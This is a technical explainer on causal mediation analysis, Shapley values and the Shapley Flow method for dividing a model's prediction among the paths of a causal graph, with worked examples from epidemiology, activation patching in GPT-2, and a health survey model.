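# Shapley Flow and causal mediation analysis: dividing a model's output among causal paths

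## Background: causal graphs, indirect effects and Shapley values

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for measuring how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to study drugs, job training and hiring decisions. Since about 2020, researchers have also used it to find the internal parts of neural networks that produce a given behaviour. Shapley Flow comes from a related line of work, which explains single predictions of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit among the inputs. *Shapley Flow* (2020), by Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, assigns that credit to the edges of a causal graph instead of its nodes. Both approaches address how much of an input's effect on the output travels along each of several causal paths.

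*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, originally from 2001) discusses an old case of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. So the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly, and comparing women who take it with women who don't shows only the net effect.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

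A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. The arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the nodes with an arrow into it, and a structural equation computes the variable from its parents and a noise term:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

The noise term Uᵢ stands for whatever else affects the variable. Variables without parents, called source nodes, get their values from outside the graph. Given the values of the source nodes and noise terms, the equations determine all the other variables.

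An intervention overrides one of the equations. The notation do(Z = z) means that Z is set to z regardless of its parents' values. This removes the arrows into Z but keeps the arrows out of it, so the change still affects the variables downstream. Forcing a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't change the weather, even though the two are normally correlated, because the graph has no arrow from needle to weather.

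Dividing up a change requires two settings of the source nodes. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) calls the reference setting the background and the input to explain the foreground. In its opening example, X1 goes from 0 to 1, with X2 = 2·X1, X3 = 3·X1 and Y = 5·X1 + X2 + X3, so Y rises from 0 to 10. Five units of that rise come through the direct arrow from X1 to Y, two through X2 and three through X3. These amounts add up to the total change, as they always do when the equations are linear.

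A smaller graph shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let X be smoke in a room, A and B two smoke detectors that copy it (A = X, B = X), and Y the alarm. An electrician can wire the alarm to ring when either detector fires (Y = A OR B) or only when both do (Y = A AND B). Either way, when X goes from 0 to 1, so does Y. How much of the change in Y passed through detector A?

### Total, direct and indirect effects

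Write 0 for the background input and 1 for the foreground input. The mediator M is the variable on the way from input to output whose part is in question, and M(0) and M(1) are its values under the two inputs. Then Y(1, M(0)) is the output in a mixed situation, where the input has its foreground value but the mediator still has the value it took under the background. The definitions are:

- Total effect = Y(1) − Y(0)
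- Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)
- Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0)

Where the equations contain noise, one averages over it.

Pearl illustrates the two natural effects with a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. The natural direct effect is the effect of giving each patient the drug while holding their aspirin at the amount they would take without it. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would take with it. These effects are called "natural" in contrast to the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter sets the same aspirin dose for everyone.

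A path-specific effect extends the idea to any chosen set of routes. Suppose X influences Z and W, Z influences W and Y, and W influences Y, and we want only the effect along X → Z → W → Y. Freezing Z or W won't do, since both have to move. Pearl's solution is to freeze arguments inside the equations. The equation for W receives the new Z but the old X, and the equation for Y receives the new W but the old Z:

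Path-specific effect = f_Y(Z(0), f_W(Z(1), X = 0)) − Y(0)

Z thus has two values at once, a new one for W and an old one for Y, which is impossible under an ordinary intervention on Z.

This is a serious obstacle in studies of people. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same people go through both conditions, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) describes a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. One question is whether the workshops relieved depression by getting people back to work. Answering it with a natural direct effect requires knowing what symptoms a person would have if they attended the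 workshops but had the job status that the booklet would have led to. Nobody can observe this combination, so the analyst has to assume something about how the two hypothetical worlds are related, and no study design can check that assumption.

### Why the effects need not add up

Singal and Michailidis give a short example in which the natural direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total effect. Let Y = X1·X2 with X2 = X1, and let X1 go from 0 to 1. The output goes from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 1·0 − 0·0 = 0, and the natural indirect effect is 0·1 − 0·0 = 0.

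Pearl illustrates this with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is therefore zero. If aspirin alone has no effect on the disease, the indirect effect is also zero. The patient still recovers under treatment, because they then take both.

Pearl's identity locates the missing unit:

Total effect (0 → 1) = natural direct effect (0 → 1) − natural indirect effect (1 → 0)

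The last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change, which starts from the foreground and moves only the mediator back, giving Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1). Subtracting this from the natural direct effect cancels the mixed term Y(1, M(0)) and leaves Y(1) − Y(0). In the product example, the reverse indirect effect is 0 − 1 = −1, and the identity becomes 1 = 0 − (−1). In a linear system, the reverse indirect effect has the same size as the forward one and the opposite sign, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. In other systems the two can differ in size, and Pearl called the relationship strange.

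The identity accounts for the total effect but doesn't determine a unique way to divide it between the paths. Under the reading above, the whole unit goes to the indirect path. Under a parallel identity, total effect = natural indirect effect minus the *direct* effect of the reverse change, the whole unit goes to the direct path. Singal and Michailidis reasonably consider this ad hoc, since the division depends on which path one switches on first.

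The same problem arises with the smoke alarm, in a form that will come up again inside neural networks. We can run two experiments on detector A. We can *insert* its foreground value into the background run by keeping the room clear and forcing A to 1, or *restore* its background value in the foreground run by filling the room with smoke and forcing A to 0. Together with the two unmodified runs, these cover all four combinations of room state and A's value.

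| Run | A | B | Y = A OR B | Y = A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreground value of A inserted (same as background value of B restored) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Foreground value of B inserted (same as background value of A restored) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Foreground | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the OR wiring, inserting either A or B raises the output from 0 to 1, so the two effects sum to 2, twice the total effect. Restoring either one has an effect of 0, because the other still fires and the alarm keeps ringing. Under the AND wiring, inserting has an effect of 0 for each detector, and restoring has an effect of 1 for each. Inserting tests whether a detector is enough to set off the alarm, and restoring tests whether the alarm can ring without it. When detectors are redundant, each is enough to set off the alarm, and the alarm doesn't depend on any single one.

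The gap between the two experiments has a formula. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write it as an interaction term:

Restoring effect − inserting effect = Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0)

For detector A, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under OR and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 under AND. A negative interaction means that the mediator matters less when the rest of the system is already in its foreground state, and a positive one means that it matters more. The total effect equals the natural direct effect plus the natural indirect effect plus the interaction, so the sum of the two natural effects is less than the total effect in the product example and exceeds it under OR.

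The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the inserting form, which Robins and Greenland had called the pure indirect effect. Steen and Vansteelandt, like Vaidvanathan and colleagues, use it for the restoring form, which Robins and Greenland called the total indirect effect. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about the same detector and call both the natural indirect effect. From here on, the term has Pearl's meaning.

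### The Shapley value

If the answer depends on the order in which one switches things on, a natural response is to average over the orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had proposed exactly this in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In his own words, from Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the value measures a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Let v(S) be the result that a set S of players achieves together. With n players, player i receives

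φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the order of arrival is random. The second is the amount i adds when it joins S. For a causal system, v(S) is the output when the components in S have their foreground values and the others have their background values.

This formula is the only rule that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to v(everyone) − v(nobody). Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who would add the same amount to every coalition. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Linearity requires that when two games are combined by adding their results, each player's shares add too, and that scaling a game scales the shares. People disagree about whether causal effects should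 satisfy efficiency.

With two players there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

φ(A) = ½ [Y(A only) − Y(neither)] + ½ [Y(both) − Y(B only)]

The first bracket is the inserting effect of A and the second is its restoring effect, so for two components the Shapley value is the average of the two experiments. A's share is ½·1 + ½·0 = ½ under OR and ½·0 + ½·1 = ½ under AND. B gets the same share, so the shares sum to 1 under both wirings. Equivalently, each detector's share is its inserting effect plus half the interaction term. Singal and Michailidis apply the same average to the direct and indirect paths of the product example, and each path gets ½.

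Combining the results of the two experiments into the single number ½ loses information an electrician would want, namely whether the detectors are redundant or jointly necessary.

With more than two components, averaging the effects of inserting and restoring a component is no longer enough to compute its Shapley value. Suppose an alarm rings when at least two of three detectors fire. Inserting any single detector has no effect, and neither does restoring any single one, since the other two still fire. Detector A makes a difference only when exactly one other detector has already fired. The Shapley formula gives weight ⅓ to inserting, ⅓ to restoring and ⅙ to each of the two intermediate cases, so A's share is ⅙ + ⅙ = ⅓.

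Singal and Michailidis borrow a more extreme version of this example from the literature on blame. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, the fish die out if at least ten of them overfish, and all hundred do. No fisherman could have saved the fish by holding back or killed them by overfishing alone. The Shapley value still assigns each fisherman 1/100 of the blame, because if they start overfishing in a random order, the tenth causes the fish to die out, and each has a 1/100 chance of being tenth. Computing Shapley values by brute force requires evaluating all 2ⁿ combinations, which is quick for three detectors but infeasible for a few hundred.

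### A neural network as a causal graph

When the variables are age, blood pressure or job status, someone has to decide which arrows belong in the graph, and may get them wrong. A neural network's graph can be read directly from its calculation, in which each step takes numbers from earlier steps and passes its result on. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) states that "the compute graph is the causal graph". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) writes out a small example in full, a network of eight input neurons, twenty-four intermediate neurons and two outputs, with every neuron a variable in a causal model.

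We can inspect every equation in such a graph, and the input determines every value. A mediation study cannot observe the same unemployed person both attending the workshop and not attending it, but we can run a network on one input, then on another, and then on the second input again with some intermediate values replaced by those from the first run. The third run computes the mixed outcome Y(1, M(0)), where 0 denotes the first input and 1 the second.

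Choosing the graph's nodes still takes judgement, because the equations don't determine which units to use. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats a network's whole computation as the full causal graph, with every component as a possible mediator, but adds that this graph is too large to make sense of directly. Researchers therefore have to choose units, which may be single neurons, groups of neurons or whole layers.

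Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the *residual stream*. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it, so the stream is a running sum of the outputs of earlier components.

An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. At each token it computes a query, compares the query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, and brings in a mixture of their values, weighted by how well each key matches. An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) passes the vector at each position separately through a small network of neurons. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

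The residual stream runs past every head and MLP layer, so whichever one a researcher picks as the mediator, there is always a path around it, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues rightly emphasize. Wherever later layers combine the two paths nonlinearly, an interaction term can appear.

### Activation patching

The standard way to measure such effects in a network is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) in one run with its activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. The experimenter measures how far this moves the scores for "Rome" and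 "Paris", and repeats the patch for every component of interest.

A patch of this kind reaches everything downstream of the component; path patching, the counterpart of Pearl's path-specific effects, limits it to chosen connections.

Practitioners usually call a prompt clean if the model shows the behaviour on it and corrupted if it doesn't. With the corrupted prompt as background and the clean prompt as foreground, patching has the same two forms as the smoke alarm experiments. *Denoising* inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and *noising* inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric, using the same AND and OR gates as examples.

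Real networks contain approximations to both gates. A later attention head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave like an imperfect OR. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the finding in *The Hydra Effect* that the backup makes up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the remaining 30% can still be detected by noising.

This affects the search for circuits, the subgraphs of a network thought to produce a behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, showed that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising does the reverse. Both methods recover everything only where contributions are additive. Most circuit searches use noising alone, so they tend to miss backups.

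The size of the discrepancy varies by task and model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several language models by each kind of effect and compared the rankings. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, the rank correlation was 0.996, so the choice of experiment hardly affected the ranking. For a task in which the model completes a span of years with a later year, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL.

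Their upper bound on the size of the interaction may explain this. The bound is the product of how much the mediator changes between the two prompts, how much the rest of the stream changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. The agreement prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, so the mediator and the rest of the stream change very little. The other task's prompts differ more.

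One attention head in GPT-2 small helps the model finish a sentence with the right name. Inserting its clean activation into a corrupted run raises the right name's lead over the wrong one by 2.575 on average, while inserting its corrupted activation into a clean run lowers the lead by only 0.294. If the head and the rest of the network were treated as two players, the head's Shapley value would be the average of these effects, about 1.43. Dividing the output among many components takes far more computation. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) splits one head's contribution among its queries, keys and values, which takes eight combinations of clean and corrupted activations. Treating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as players would take 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, more than 10⁴³.

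Averaging over orders does not make up for a badly chosen background, because patching traces only the *difference* between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to which politician is named. A component that registers "the answer is a country" has the same activation in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it.

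## A survival prediction explained edge by edge with Shapley Flow

*Shapley Flow* starts from a graph adapted from one of Pearl's textbooks. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and a model predicts how likely the pavement is to be slippery. The model takes all four variables as inputs, but its output depends directly on only the sprinkler and the pavement.

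A made-up example shows why credit is hard to divide here. The background is the rainy season, with rain, the sprinkler off and the pavement wet. The foreground is the dry season, with no rain, the sprinkler on and the pavement also wet. Suppose the model adds 0.7 for wet pavement and 0.2 for a running sprinkler. Its output rises from 0.7 in the background to 0.9 in the foreground, and an explanation has to account for the increase of 0.2.

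### Credit for variables

SHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions, treats the input features as the players of a Shapley game. In its simplest version, independent SHAP, each feature keeps its background value until its turn, even if its causes have already changed. The pavement is wet in both seasons, so the sprinkler gets all 0.2 of the credit and the other variables get none. The season would get no credit whatever numbers we chose, because the model doesn't use it directly, even though the change of season caused all the other changes.

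Switching features independently also creates cases that never occur. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". On-manifold SHAP avoids such records by drawing the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. Frye and colleagues keep this value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. The resulting asymmetric Shapley values don't satisfy the symmetry axiom but still satisfy the other three. In the sprinkler example, the season comes first and everything else follows from it, so the season gets the whole 0.2. The sprinkler gets nothing, although switching it off in the dry season would reduce the output to 0.

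This restriction can greatly change a ranking. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

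v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This is the expected output when someone sets the features in S to their foreground values and lets the consequences follow. A variable's credit now includes its effects through other variables. But a cause and its effect have to share the credit for any change that either could bring about. With the same background throughout, the methods give these credits in the sprinkler example:

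| Method | Season | Rain | Sprinkler | Wet pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Rain has a negative causal Shapley value because stopping the rain before anything else changes leaves the pavement dry.

*Shapley Flow* objects that, under this sharing, a feature loses credit merely because the graph also includes variables downstream of it. In a chain of four variables, where each is an exact copy of the one before and the model uses only the last, each variable's causal Shapley value is a quarter of the change. If we add another copy at the end and the model uses that one instead, each share drops to a fifth, although the first variable has as much influence as before.

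Shapley Flow avoids this by giving credit to the arrows instead of the variables. In the chain, every arrow on the way to the output gets the whole change, however long the chain is.

### Messages along edges

Each edge carries the current value of one node to the next. Every node starts at its background value. When an edge transmits, the receiving node recomputes its value from the new input and the last values it received from its other parents. Until an edge transmits, the receiving node keeps using the parent's background value. This applies Pearl's technique of freezing arguments inside the equations to one edge at a time.

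A history is a list of transmissions that takes the whole system from background to foreground, and a coalition is the beginning of such a list. The same edge can occur twice in a history, because the node it starts from can change twice. In an ordinary Shapley game, only a coalition's members matter, but here their order matters too.

The algorithm is a depth-first search that starts at the source node. It picks an outgoing edge, transmits along it, moves to the node at the other end, and repeats this until it reaches the output. Every edge on the route from source to output gets credit for the resulting change in output. The search then backs up to the last node with an unused outgoing edge and continues from there. Once it has used every route, all nodes have their foreground values. The final credits are averages over all the orders in which the search could take the outgoing edges.

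The sprinkler graph has three routes from season to output:

- R: season → rain → pavement → output
- P: season → sprinkler → pavement → output
- D: season → sprinkler → output

Three routes have six possible orders, but a depth-first search can produce only four, because once it reaches the sprinkler it must finish both P and D before starting R.

| Order | Change from R | Change from P | Change from D |
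|---|---|---|---|
| R, P, D | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| R, D, P | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| P, D, R | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| D, P, R | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Average | −0.35 | +0.35 | +0.2 |

In general, the credit of a path p is

φ(p) = average over all depth-first orders of [ output after p and the paths before it − output after only the paths before it ]

and the credit of an edge e is the sum over the paths that run through it:

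φ(e) = Σ φ(p), over all paths p that contain e

The edge from season to sprinkler therefore gets 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55, and the edge from season to rain gets −0.35. The edge from pavement to output gets −0.35 + 0.35 = 0. Independent SHAP also gave the pavement zero, but the edges leading into it show that the rain stopped wetting the pavement and the sprinkler started, and that these two changes cancelled. A variable's overall credit is the sum of the credits of its outgoing edges.

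### Explanation boundaries and the four axioms

An explanation boundary is a cut that divides the nodes into a data side D, which includes all the sources, and a model side F, which includes the output. Every edge that crosses it points from D to F. Everything in F is treated as the model to be explained. The sprinkler graph has five such boundaries. If D contains only the season, the crossing edges have credits of −0.35 and 0.55. If D also contains rain and the sprinkler, the crossing edges are rain → pavement (−0.35), sprinkler → pavement (0.35) and sprinkler → output (0.2). The credits of the crossing edges add up to 0.2 at all five boundaries.

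*Shapley Flow* uses this idea to explain a long-running dispute about SHAP. Some researchers want to change features independently, to be "true to the model", while others want to keep feature combinations realistic, to be "true to the data". According to the paper, the two sides are explaining different models. Independent SHAP puts the boundary just before f, and asymmetric Shapley values put it just after the source nodes. On-manifold SHAP without a causal graph also fits the scheme, with an added layer of imputed features and an arrow from every real feature to every imputed one.

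The method satisfies four axioms, three of them adapted from Shapley's, with x as the foreground input and x′ as the background input:

- Efficiency: on every boundary, the credits of the crossing edges add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: as for the Shapley value.
- Dummy player (Shapley's null player, applied to edges): an edge that never changes the output gets 0.
- Boundary consistency: an edge that crosses two boundaries gets the same credit under both.

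Efficiency and boundary consistency together imply conservation of flow: the total credit entering an intermediate node equals the total credit leaving it. When a boundary moves past one node, the node's outgoing edges replace its incoming edges in the cut, while the other crossing edges keep their credits and the total stays the same. Boundary consistency also allows the internal steps of f to be drawn as further nodes without changing the credits upstream.

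### Why the solution is unique

The proof first shows that at most one set of credits can satisfy the axioms. For a given boundary and ordered list of transmissions O, it uses a game whose value is 1 if the coalition begins with O and 0 otherwise. Only the last edge in O changes the value, so the other crossing edges get 0 by the dummy axiom. The efficiency axiom then determines the last edge's credit.

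These simple games are linearly independent. If a weighted sum of them were zero everywhere but had some nonzero weights, we could evaluate it at S, a shortest list with a nonzero weight. The only games that are nonzero at S are those for S itself and for shorter lists that S begins with. The shorter lists have zero weight, so the weight of S must also be zero, which is a contradiction. Every payoff function is therefore a weighted sum of simple games in exactly one way, and linearity determines its credits. Since every edge crosses some boundary, this determines the credit of every edge in the graph.

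Shapley's symmetry axiom is missing from the list, but the definition of efficiency brings in equal treatment. When the payoff comes from an actual model, every history ends at f(x). In the artificial games of the proof, the final payoff depends on the history, and the paper defines the total to share out as the plain average over the allowed histories. If an analyst used only the last two rows of the sprinkler table, the credits would be 0, 0 and 0.2, which still add up to 0.2 on every boundary. So the uniqueness result depends on weighting the histories equally, which is a reasonable but additional choice. Singal and Michailidis later derived a different rule, the recursive Shapley value, from four flow-based properties.

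The second half of the proof shows that depth-first search satisfies the axioms. Efficiency holds because each run ends with all nodes at their foreground values, and every change in the output must cross the boundary. Boundary consistency holds because whenever a node changes, the search follows all its outgoing edges before doing anything else. Moving the boundary past that node only divides the upstream edges' credit among the node's outgoing edges.

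Averaging over all possible histories would break this, as an appendix shows with a small graph. Edges a and d leave the source, and d leads to a node with two outgoing edges, b and c, which can transmit only after d. This allows eight histories (the appendix omits the history d, a, b, c). An early boundary cuts a and d, and a later one cuts a, b and c, so edge a crosses both.

The appendix constructs a special payoff for this graph, but an ordinary function causes the same conflict. Let the output be 1 if the message on a has arrived and exactly one of b and c has. The output is then 0 at both the start and the end. In the histories d, c, a, b and d, b, a, c, the arrival of a raises the output to 1 and the last message returns it to 0. In the other six histories, a does not change the output, so its average credit under the later boundary is 2/8 = ¼. Under the early boundary, b and c transmit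 as one step inside the model, so the output stays at 0 and a must get 0. Depth-first search removes the conflict by excluding the four histories in which a comes after d but before b and c have both finished.

### Twelve orders out of twenty-four

The same restriction affects the results in a graph that is common in medical research. An exposure X influences two mediators, M1 and M2, and an outcome Y. M1 also influences M2, and both mediators influence Y. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015) studied heavy drinking (X), body mass index (M1), a liver enzyme (M2) and systolic blood pressure (Y) in 1,275 Russian men.

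Four paths lead from X to Y: the direct one, one through M1 alone, one through M2 alone and one through M1 and then M2. The outcome in a mixed situation therefore has four settings:

Y( x, M1(x′), M2( x″, M1(x‴) ) )

Each setting belongs to one path and can be 0 or 1. Switching the four settings from 0 to 1 one at a time splits the total effect into four path-specific effects, and there are 4! = 24 possible orders. Daniel and colleagues also get 24, by counting sums of path-specific effects. Each path's effect has eight versions, because the other three settings can each be 0 or 1. Picking one version per path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums, and exactly 24 of them always equal the total effect. With n mediators in a fixed causal order, there are (2ⁿ)! ways to split the total effect, which is 2 for one mediator and 40,320 for three.

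Depth-first search uses 12 of the 24 orders. Once it reaches M1, it must finish both of M1's outgoing edges before moving on, so the two paths through M1 are always next to each other. If we treat these two paths as one block, there are 3! = 6 ways to arrange the block and the other two paths, and two orders within the block, which gives 6 × 2 = 12.

This matters, for example, when M2 = X·M1, Y = X·M1·M2, and X goes from 0 to 1. Y becomes 1 only when all four paths are on, so the last path in each order gets credit for the whole increase in Y.

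| Path | Average over all 24 orders | Average over the 12 depth-first orders |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | ¼ | ⅓ |
| X → M2 → Y | ¼ | ⅓ |
| X → M1 → Y | ¼ | ⅙ |
| X → M1 → M2 → Y | ¼ | ⅙ |

Suppose someone treats everything after X as a black box. They find three edges entering it, all necessary, and give each ⅓. If they then draw M1 in detail, they count four paths. The depth-first orders still give the direct edge ⅓, and the two paths through M1 divide the ⅓ that belongs to X → M1. Equal shares for the four paths may look fairer, but they would reduce the direct edge to ¼ even though the system hasn't changed.

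Daniel and colleagues propose averaging all 24 decompositions as a summary, which gives the ordinary Shapley value with the paths as players. They say they know of no intuitive interpretation of this average for two or more mediators. In their data, the choice of decomposition made little difference. The total effect of heavy drinking was 7.63 mmHg, with a wide confidence interval (3.89 to 11.37). The eight versions of the direct effect ranged only from 5.07 to 5.25, and those of the effect through the enzyme alone from 2.85 to 3.10. The evidence for interactions between the variables was weak, and without interactions all 24 decompositions agree.

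The 12 depth-first orders also have an advantage in studies of people. Daniel and colleagues show that, under the usual assumptions about confounding, data can identify the effects along X → Y and X → M2 → Y as long as M1 has the same value in both of its places in the formula. For those two paths, depth-first orders use exactly these versions of the effects. Dividing M1's credit between its two outgoing edges is harder because M1 must have its old value in one place and its new value in the other. As in the job-search study, nobody can observe that combination, so Daniel and colleagues vary the assumed correlation between a person's body mass index with and without heavy drinking and check how much the results change.

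### SHAP, asymmetric values and the Owen value as special cases

The Owen value, long known in game theory, keeps related players together. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains it as a Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively. For groups of two, *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) gives a player's share as the average of what it adds before its partner and what it adds after it, averaged over the possible sets of other whole groups already present. The two paths through M1 are such a pair. When the causal graph is a tree, the credits on the edges into its leaves are the Owen value for the groups that the branches form.

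If the graph is flat, with every feature connected directly to the model, Shapley Flow gives the same numbers as SHAP. If the graph captures all the dependencies among the features, the credits assigned to the source nodes are asymmetric Shapley values.

An example from Heskes and colleagues shows both in a single graph. Season influences temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Temperature also depends on the day's weather, which a noise node can represent. Suppose each additional degree adds 100 rentals to the prediction. On a winter day, the season alone would put the temperature 10 degrees below the yearly average, but this day is mild and only 4 degrees below, so the model predicts 400 fewer rentals than it would at the average temperature.

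Independent SHAP gives season 0 and temperature −400. Asymmetric Shapley values give season −1,000 and temperature +600, and causal Shapley values give season −500 and temperature +100. Shapley Flow gives −1,000 to the edge from season to temperature, +600 to the edge from the noise node to temperature, and −400 to the edge from temperature to rentals. The first two edges match the asymmetric values, and the last matches the independent SHAP value for temperature. On an autumn day with the same temperature, when the season alone would have put it 1 degree above average, the season edge would get +100 and the noise edge −500, but the last edge would still get −400.

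However, Shapley Flow's credits on the last edges do not always match SHAP's. In the example with Y = X·M1·M2, independent SHAP gives X, M1 and M2 ⅓ each. Shapley Flow gives the edges from X, M1 and M2 into Y ⅓, ⅙ and ½, because M2's edge carries two paths. When features interact in the model and also influence one another, the credits on the edges into the model's output depend on the graph upstream.

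### The health survey

*Shapley Flow* applies the method to a US health and nutrition survey with 9,932 people and 18 demographic and laboratory measurements. The model consists of 100 boosted decision trees, built with the XGBoost library, and predicts the logarithm of a person's relative risk of death. An increase of 0.10 in the output therefore corresponds to about 11% higher risk.

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg drew the causal graph by hand and call it an oversimplification. Age, race and sex are sources because they precede everything else. They influence the poverty index, and all four influence the health measurements. Pulse pressure has arrows from systolic and diastolic blood pressure because it is the difference between them. The graph also has nodes for groups of related measurements, such as blood pressure, iron, blood protein and inflammation.

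The graph gives only the arrows, so the researchers fitted a further XGBoost model for each node to predict it from its parents. Each node except the output also has a noise node. For a continuous variable, the noise is the difference between the actual and predicted values. For a categorical variable, it is a random number that selects the category. If the model predicts a 30% chance of category 0 and the person is in category 0, the number must lie between 0 and 0.3, and the method averages over several draws from that range.

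There are too many edges to try every order, so the researchers sampled 10,000 orders for each method. They compared each person with one randomly chosen background person.

They began with linear models, for which the true effects can be calculated from the coefficients. A feature's true direct effect is its coefficient times its change in value. The indirect effect, as the paper defines it, is the change in output after an intervention on the feature, including any change that travels along its direct arrow. They used both the survey data and synthetic data from a random linear graph with ten nodes. The table gives the mean absolute error over 1,000 test cases and all the nodes.

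| Method | Direct, survey | Direct, synthetic | Indirect, survey | Indirect, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| On-manifold SHAP | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the last row are less impressive than they look because, in a linear system, the order of transmission makes no difference and an edge's credit is by definition the effect that travels along it. The "true" indirect effects also come from the assumed graph. The test confirms that the algorithm is consistent with that graph, but it would have given the same result if half the arrows in the health survey graph had pointed the wrong way. The other methods produce one number per feature, so none of them could have matched both of two different targets.

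In one case, Shapley Flow explains the nonlinear survival model's prediction for a 40-year-old by comparing that person with a 35-year-old background person. The 40-year-old has lower serum magnesium (1.19 versus 1.37) and lower serum protein (6.5 versus 7.6).

| Feature | Independent SHAP | On-manifold SHAP | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.10 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| Serum magnesium | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
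| Serum protein | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Blood protein (group) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Blood pressure (group) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.14 |

Independent SHAP covers only the direct effect of age. The asymmetric value is higher because, in the assumed graph, age also raises the risk through blood pressure. Shapley Flow shows the two routes separately. In the asymmetric column, serum protein's credit goes to the group node upstream of it, so a reader could think the measurement doesn't affect the model's output.

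On-manifold SHAP gives age the wrong sign, as if being five years older protected this person, although older people in the data die sooner. The error comes from the orders in which magnesium precedes age. People with this person's magnesium level are older than 40 on average, so filling in magnesium first raises the expected age above 40, and the effect of that increase is credited to magnesium. Filling in the true age of 40 then counts as a decrease in age.

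The problem does not depend on an unlucky choice of background. In another case, the background was 100 people with a mean age of 50. For a 51-year-old woman, independent SHAP attributed −0.07 to age, asymmetric values −0.08 and on-manifold SHAP +0.23. This time the expected age given her systolic blood pressure was too low.

The researchers computed the asymmetric column with Shapley Flow itself, using the credit of each feature's noise node as its value, because no public code for asymmetric Shapley values existed at the time. (The package *shapr* (2025) now computes asymmetric and causal Shapley values in R and Python.) This substitution makes no difference in a linear model but can in a nonlinear one, because Frye and colleagues always set a feature after its causes, whereas Shapley Flow may change the feature's noise node before them.

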